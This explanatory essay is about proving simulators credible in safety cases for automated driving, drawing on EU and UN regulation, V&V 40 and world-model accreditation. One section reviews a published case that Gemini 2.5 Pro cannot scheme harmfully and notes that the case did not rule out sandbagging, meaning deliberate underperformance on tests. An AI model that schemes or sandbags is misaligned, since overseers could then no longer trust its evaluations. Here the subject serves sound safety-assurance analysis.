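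A safety margin helps only if it is wide enough to cover the dangerous mode. The hasty planner clears the crossing about half a second before a half-yielding driver arrives, so it would pass a test that required a half-second margin. But a driver who keeps going arrives a second and a half earlier than the half-yielding one, about a second before the planner has cleared the crossing.

Other parts of the EU rule are unlikely to fill the gap. Manufacturers have to vary the simulator's parameters slightly to see how the results change, but a slight change in average braking shifts the single peak in the simulated distribution without splitting it. They also have to compare different modelling approaches where possible, but two networks trained on squared error will tend to predict the same wrong average. A histogram of real and simulated braking would show the problem at once, and the rule does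 not prevent manufacturers from submitting one.

### The new UN rules

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, virtual test tools will have to meet "strict credibility criteria", and manufacturers will have to monitor their vehicles after release. The rules consist of Regulation 185, which lets countries recognise one another's approvals, and a parallel global technical regulation.

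The formal notice for Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News, by contrast, expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

The forum is part of UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe. Session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explain that the rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. For the parallel regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposes that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to explain one paragraph of Regulation 185, says assessors may also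 run their own confirmatory tests virtually if they stay within that scope.

These summaries mention neither variance nor separate groups of outcomes, so manufacturers should not assume that the EU clause carries over unchanged. The wording may also change. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists October 2026 papers on a second phase of work. One reviews the provisions on credibility and testing. Another, from Japan, proposes examining cars in which a single AI model does all the driving, because their behaviour is hard to reproduce and explain. The second phase would be a good time to ask for the distribution of outcomes as well as its variance.

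### A standard for medical devices

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for assessing the credibility of computer models used for medical devices. An assessment starts by defining the question the model will help answer and the model's role in answering it. The required rigour then depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The EU rule uses nearly the same two factors, but mainly to decide which tools need a full assessment, while V&V 40 also uses them to guide how thorough each part of the assessment should be.

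The same driving simulator might therefore need very different evidence in two projects. A mistake wastes a day if engineers are using the simulator to choose which of two planners to try first on a test track, but it could kill somebody if the simulator supplies the only evidence about distracted drivers before a public launch.

V&V 40 also calls for a check that the quantities developers compared with reality are relevant to the decision. A model of an artificial hip might match the average load in laboratory tests when the decision depends on whether the hip breaks in the heaviest patients. An assessor who applied this check to the left turn would reject average braking as a test of the simulator, because a crash depends on whether the other car arrives before the planner's car has cleared the crossing.

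### Five levels for world models

V&V 40 and the EU rule largely assume a simulator that engineers can inspect part by part. In July 2026, Oefinger and colleagues proposed five levels for accrediting world models that generate video. A model must pass each level before it can move to the next.

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated scenes look realistic and stay stable |
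| L1 | Different actions produce correspondingly different scenes |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within declared conditions and for a declared time, and the simulator refuses inputs outside those conditions |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the system under test |
| L4 | Within the declared conditions, results in simulation correlate with real results |

Only at L4 does a result in the simulator count as evidence that the tested system is safe.

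Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips, each with a command for one of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. A separate network then classified the manoeuvre in each generated video and estimated the car's path.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
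| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Manoeuvre matched the command | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time for which that average stayed within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista made better video than Epona but followed commands less well, so a developer who chose by appearance would have picked the model less suited to testing a planner. This one clear reversal is enough to show that good video does not guarantee a good test, though we can't tell from two models how often this happens. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Vista's videos came from an earlier benchmark while the researchers generated Epona's themselves.

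Neither model would be ready for the left-turn test, because the hasty planner needs five seconds to clear the crossing and neither model followed commands accurately for that long. The measurements also cover only the automated car's path, so they do not show whether oncoming drivers in the generated scenes behave like real ones.

The levels do not require a model to produce several outcomes for the same action. L1 requires different scenes when the action changes, and a simulator in which every oncoming driver half-yields could meet this standard. At L2, a detector for unfamiliar inputs would flag nothing, because a hidden cause does not show in the image.

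L4 would probably detect the half-yielding driver problem, since the simulator ranks the two planners in the wrong order. But correlation doesn't measure scale. For example, three planners might crash in 1%, 2% and 4% of real turns but in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of simulated ones, because dangerous drivers are ten times too rare in the simulation. The correlation would be perfect even though every simulated crash rate is a tenth of the real one. A developer could close both gaps by also showing that repeated rollouts of the same scene and action produce each real mode about as often as it occurs on the road.

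### Evidence about frontier AI

Safety cases for advanced AI models also have to connect behaviour in tests with behaviour in use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The case relied on tests of stealth and situational awareness, the model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

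In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether the test results were more likely if each claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in deployment. They gave no numerical ratings, because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

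They also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The published case described the assured system and its surroundings in too little detail. It left unclear whether the claim covered tools and long-term memory, which teams would use the model, and who would oversee it. Without this information, nobody can judge how closely the tests resembled real use. However, the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or published it only as research.

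Their question about evidence can be put as a formula and applied to simulators. Let *C* be the claim that a planner is safe and *E* the result that it completed 10,000 simulated turns without a crash. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the claim is true:

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}$$

Suppose the only doubt is whether the planner crashes with drivers who keep going, as the hasty one does. If every simulated driver half yields, the planner completes all 10,000 turns whether or not it has this fault. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the simulations don't change the odds.

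*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets a much more ambitious standard. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bound the probability that it does.

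Parts of this programme have begun to appear. Bengio and colleagues' bound over plausible theories addresses uncertainty about which world model is right. For individual controllers, Oefinger and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues from December 2025, which verifies camera-based controllers by calculating which states they can reach in a learned world model. That model is deterministic. If such a model predicted that every driver half yields, a verifier could correctly prove that the hasty planner never crashes in the model, but the conclusion would be false on real roads. The approach is much further off for frontier AI, since DeepMind's published case had no explicit model of the deployment.

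### The evidence a safety case should give

The middle column below lists requirements and recommendations from existing rules, reviews and proposals. The last column contains inferences from how hidden causes produce errors, not from those sources.

| Evidence | Already asked for | Inferred addition |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity claimed | A clear test objective (EU rule) and a full definition of the safety property (Barrett and colleagues) | Whether the figure is a mean, a probability of harm or a total over many cases |
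| Hidden causes | Assumptions and sources of uncertainty (EU rule) | Unobserved causes that could split the outcomes, and whether many cases share them |
| Outcome distribution | Variance (EU rule) | The whole distribution for the same scene and action |
| Checks against real data | Comparison with real measurements (EU rule) | A separate comparison for each mode |
| Response to interventions | Scenes that follow the tested system's actions (Oefinger and colleagues) | Hidden causes that stay the same when only the action changes |
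| Limits of use | Declared conditions (EU rule, Oefinger and colleagues) | The places, dates and groups of people for which developers checked the modes |
| Missing modes | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (Oefinger and colleagues) | An upper bound on the share of real cases that the simulator never produces |
| Monitoring after release | Reports of collisions and other safety problems (EU rule) | Results for each mode, and a trigger for withdrawing the claim |

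Developers can detect a hidden cause without identifying it by collecting recorded approaches that look nearly identical for the first second and plotting how hard each driver brakes afterwards. Two clusters would show that something missing from the simulator's inputs accounts for the difference in braking. A single cluster is less informative, because all the recordings may come from one town or one kind of day.

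Checking each mode takes more data than checking an average. Suppose 2% of oncoming drivers slow gently and then carry on, the behaviour that defeats the careful planner. A set of 3,000 recordings would contain about 60 such cases. That is enough to estimate their share to within about half a percentage point, but not to learn much about rarer variations, such as drivers who do this in heavy rain.

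Engineers can use a test track to check how a simulator responds to interventions. A hired driver draws a card that says whether to yield, and the automated car is set at random to turn early or to wait. The car's action cannot affect which card the driver drew. If simulated drivers nevertheless intend to yield more often when the automated car turns early, the simulator makes the same mistake as in the parked truck example.

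The limits of use should include the exact version of the simulator. The EU rule already requires manufacturers to store every version that produced data for an approval. Storing versions is harder when the simulator relies on another company's language model, since Lee and colleagues warn that such models can change without notice. For example, if a pharmacy tests its assistant on simulated customers, a change to the model could make those customers volunteer more information than before.

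After releasing vehicles, EU manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and show every year that the vehicles perform as originally assessed. They are expected to give the yearly figures as totals per hour or per kilometre, which can hide a problem with one kind of driver. Near misses can reveal such a problem sooner because they are more common than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of a driving dataset with 5,262 near-crashes and 1,402 crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

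### Rewriting a weak claim

Suppose a company wants to test left turns on public roads with a trained safety driver at the wheel. It sets a limit of one intervention by the safety driver in 500 turns, or 0.2%, and its safety case makes this claim:

> Mean simulated harm is below the limit.

The claim can be true of a planner that is far over the limit in real driving. Suppose the careful planner needs an intervention whenever the other driver slows gently and carries on. If such drivers make up one in 1,000 simulated approaches but one in 50 real ones, the intervention rate is 0.1% in simulation, half the limit, and 2% in reality, ten times the limit.

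The company therefore changes the planner so that it turns only when the other car has slowed sharply. It runs 10,000 simulated turns with each of the three known kinds of driver, and none needs an intervention. It also takes 3,000 new recordings of real approaches and finds that the simulator can produce something similar to every one. To be 95% confident in all four results together, it allows each a 1.25% chance of error:

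$$\frac{-\ln 0.0125}{10{,}000}+\frac{-\ln 0.0125}{3{,}000}\approx 0.044\%+0.146\%=0.19\%$$

As in the earlier bound for the fork, the first term covers failures with any one known kind of driver, and the second covers real approaches that the simulator cannot produce. The company can now make a claim that an outsider could check:

> At the 12 listed junctions, in daylight and dry weather, version 3 of the planner will need the safety driver to intervene in at most one in 500 left turns across traffic. We have 95% confidence in this figure for any mix of drivers who keep going, yield, or slow and then carry on. The figure includes an allowance of 0.15% for behaviour that our simulator does not produce. We assume that simulated drivers of each kind behave like real ones, which we checked in the attached track tests. We will suspend the trial if the safety driver has to intervene nine times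 in the first 2,000 turns, and repeat the assessment if we change the planner or the simulator.

The figure holds for any mix of drivers because it uses the same limit for every kind. If more people start to keep going, perhaps because they learn that automated cars always wait, the company doesn't have to recalculate it. The trigger is set at nine interventions because, at a true rate of one in 500, the company would expect four in 2,000 turns and would see nine or more only about 2% of the time.

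The assumption about the track tests is the weakest part of the claim, because hired drivers on a closed track know they are in a test and may brake more predictably than commuters. But a reviewer can see and challenge this assumption, which the original claim did not allow.

### Cost and the impossibility of proof

Some of this work takes little effort, although developers may object that there is too much of it overall. A company that has trained a simulator on recordings can plot histograms from the same recordings, and 30,000 simulated turns may take only a night. New recordings, track tests and outside review take much more work. Six people spent a total of about four months on Barrett and colleagues' review, which was a single round of comments on a published case.

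That expense is reasonable for a car or a frontier model but not for every use of a simulator. A company that uses simulated customers to choose the colour of a button does not need to bound the share of missing customers. Under the EU rule, assessors can also exempt tools that have little effect on safety. When the evidence matters and the developer cannot afford it, the honest course is to claim less, for example by listing three junctions instead of 12.

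A more fundamental problem is that no developer can prove that a list of hidden causes is complete, and more data will not always reduce the remaining doubt to an acceptable level. One intervention in 500 turns is tolerable only because a safety driver is there to intervene. For a driverless car with a limit of one crash in a million turns, the same method would need at least 4.4 million independent recordings, all with a match in the simulator.

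The EU rule requires that the risk be no greater than with a human driver in comparable situations, so a safety case does not have to prove that nothing can go wrong. People are also bad at predicting one another, and they would still do all the driving if the standard were one that no automated car could meet.

Developers can also reduce harm from causes nobody has listed. The 2026 amendment limits automated valet parking to 30 kilometres an hour. At that speed a car has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50, and needs roughly 36% of the braking distance, whatever the reason somebody steps in front of it.
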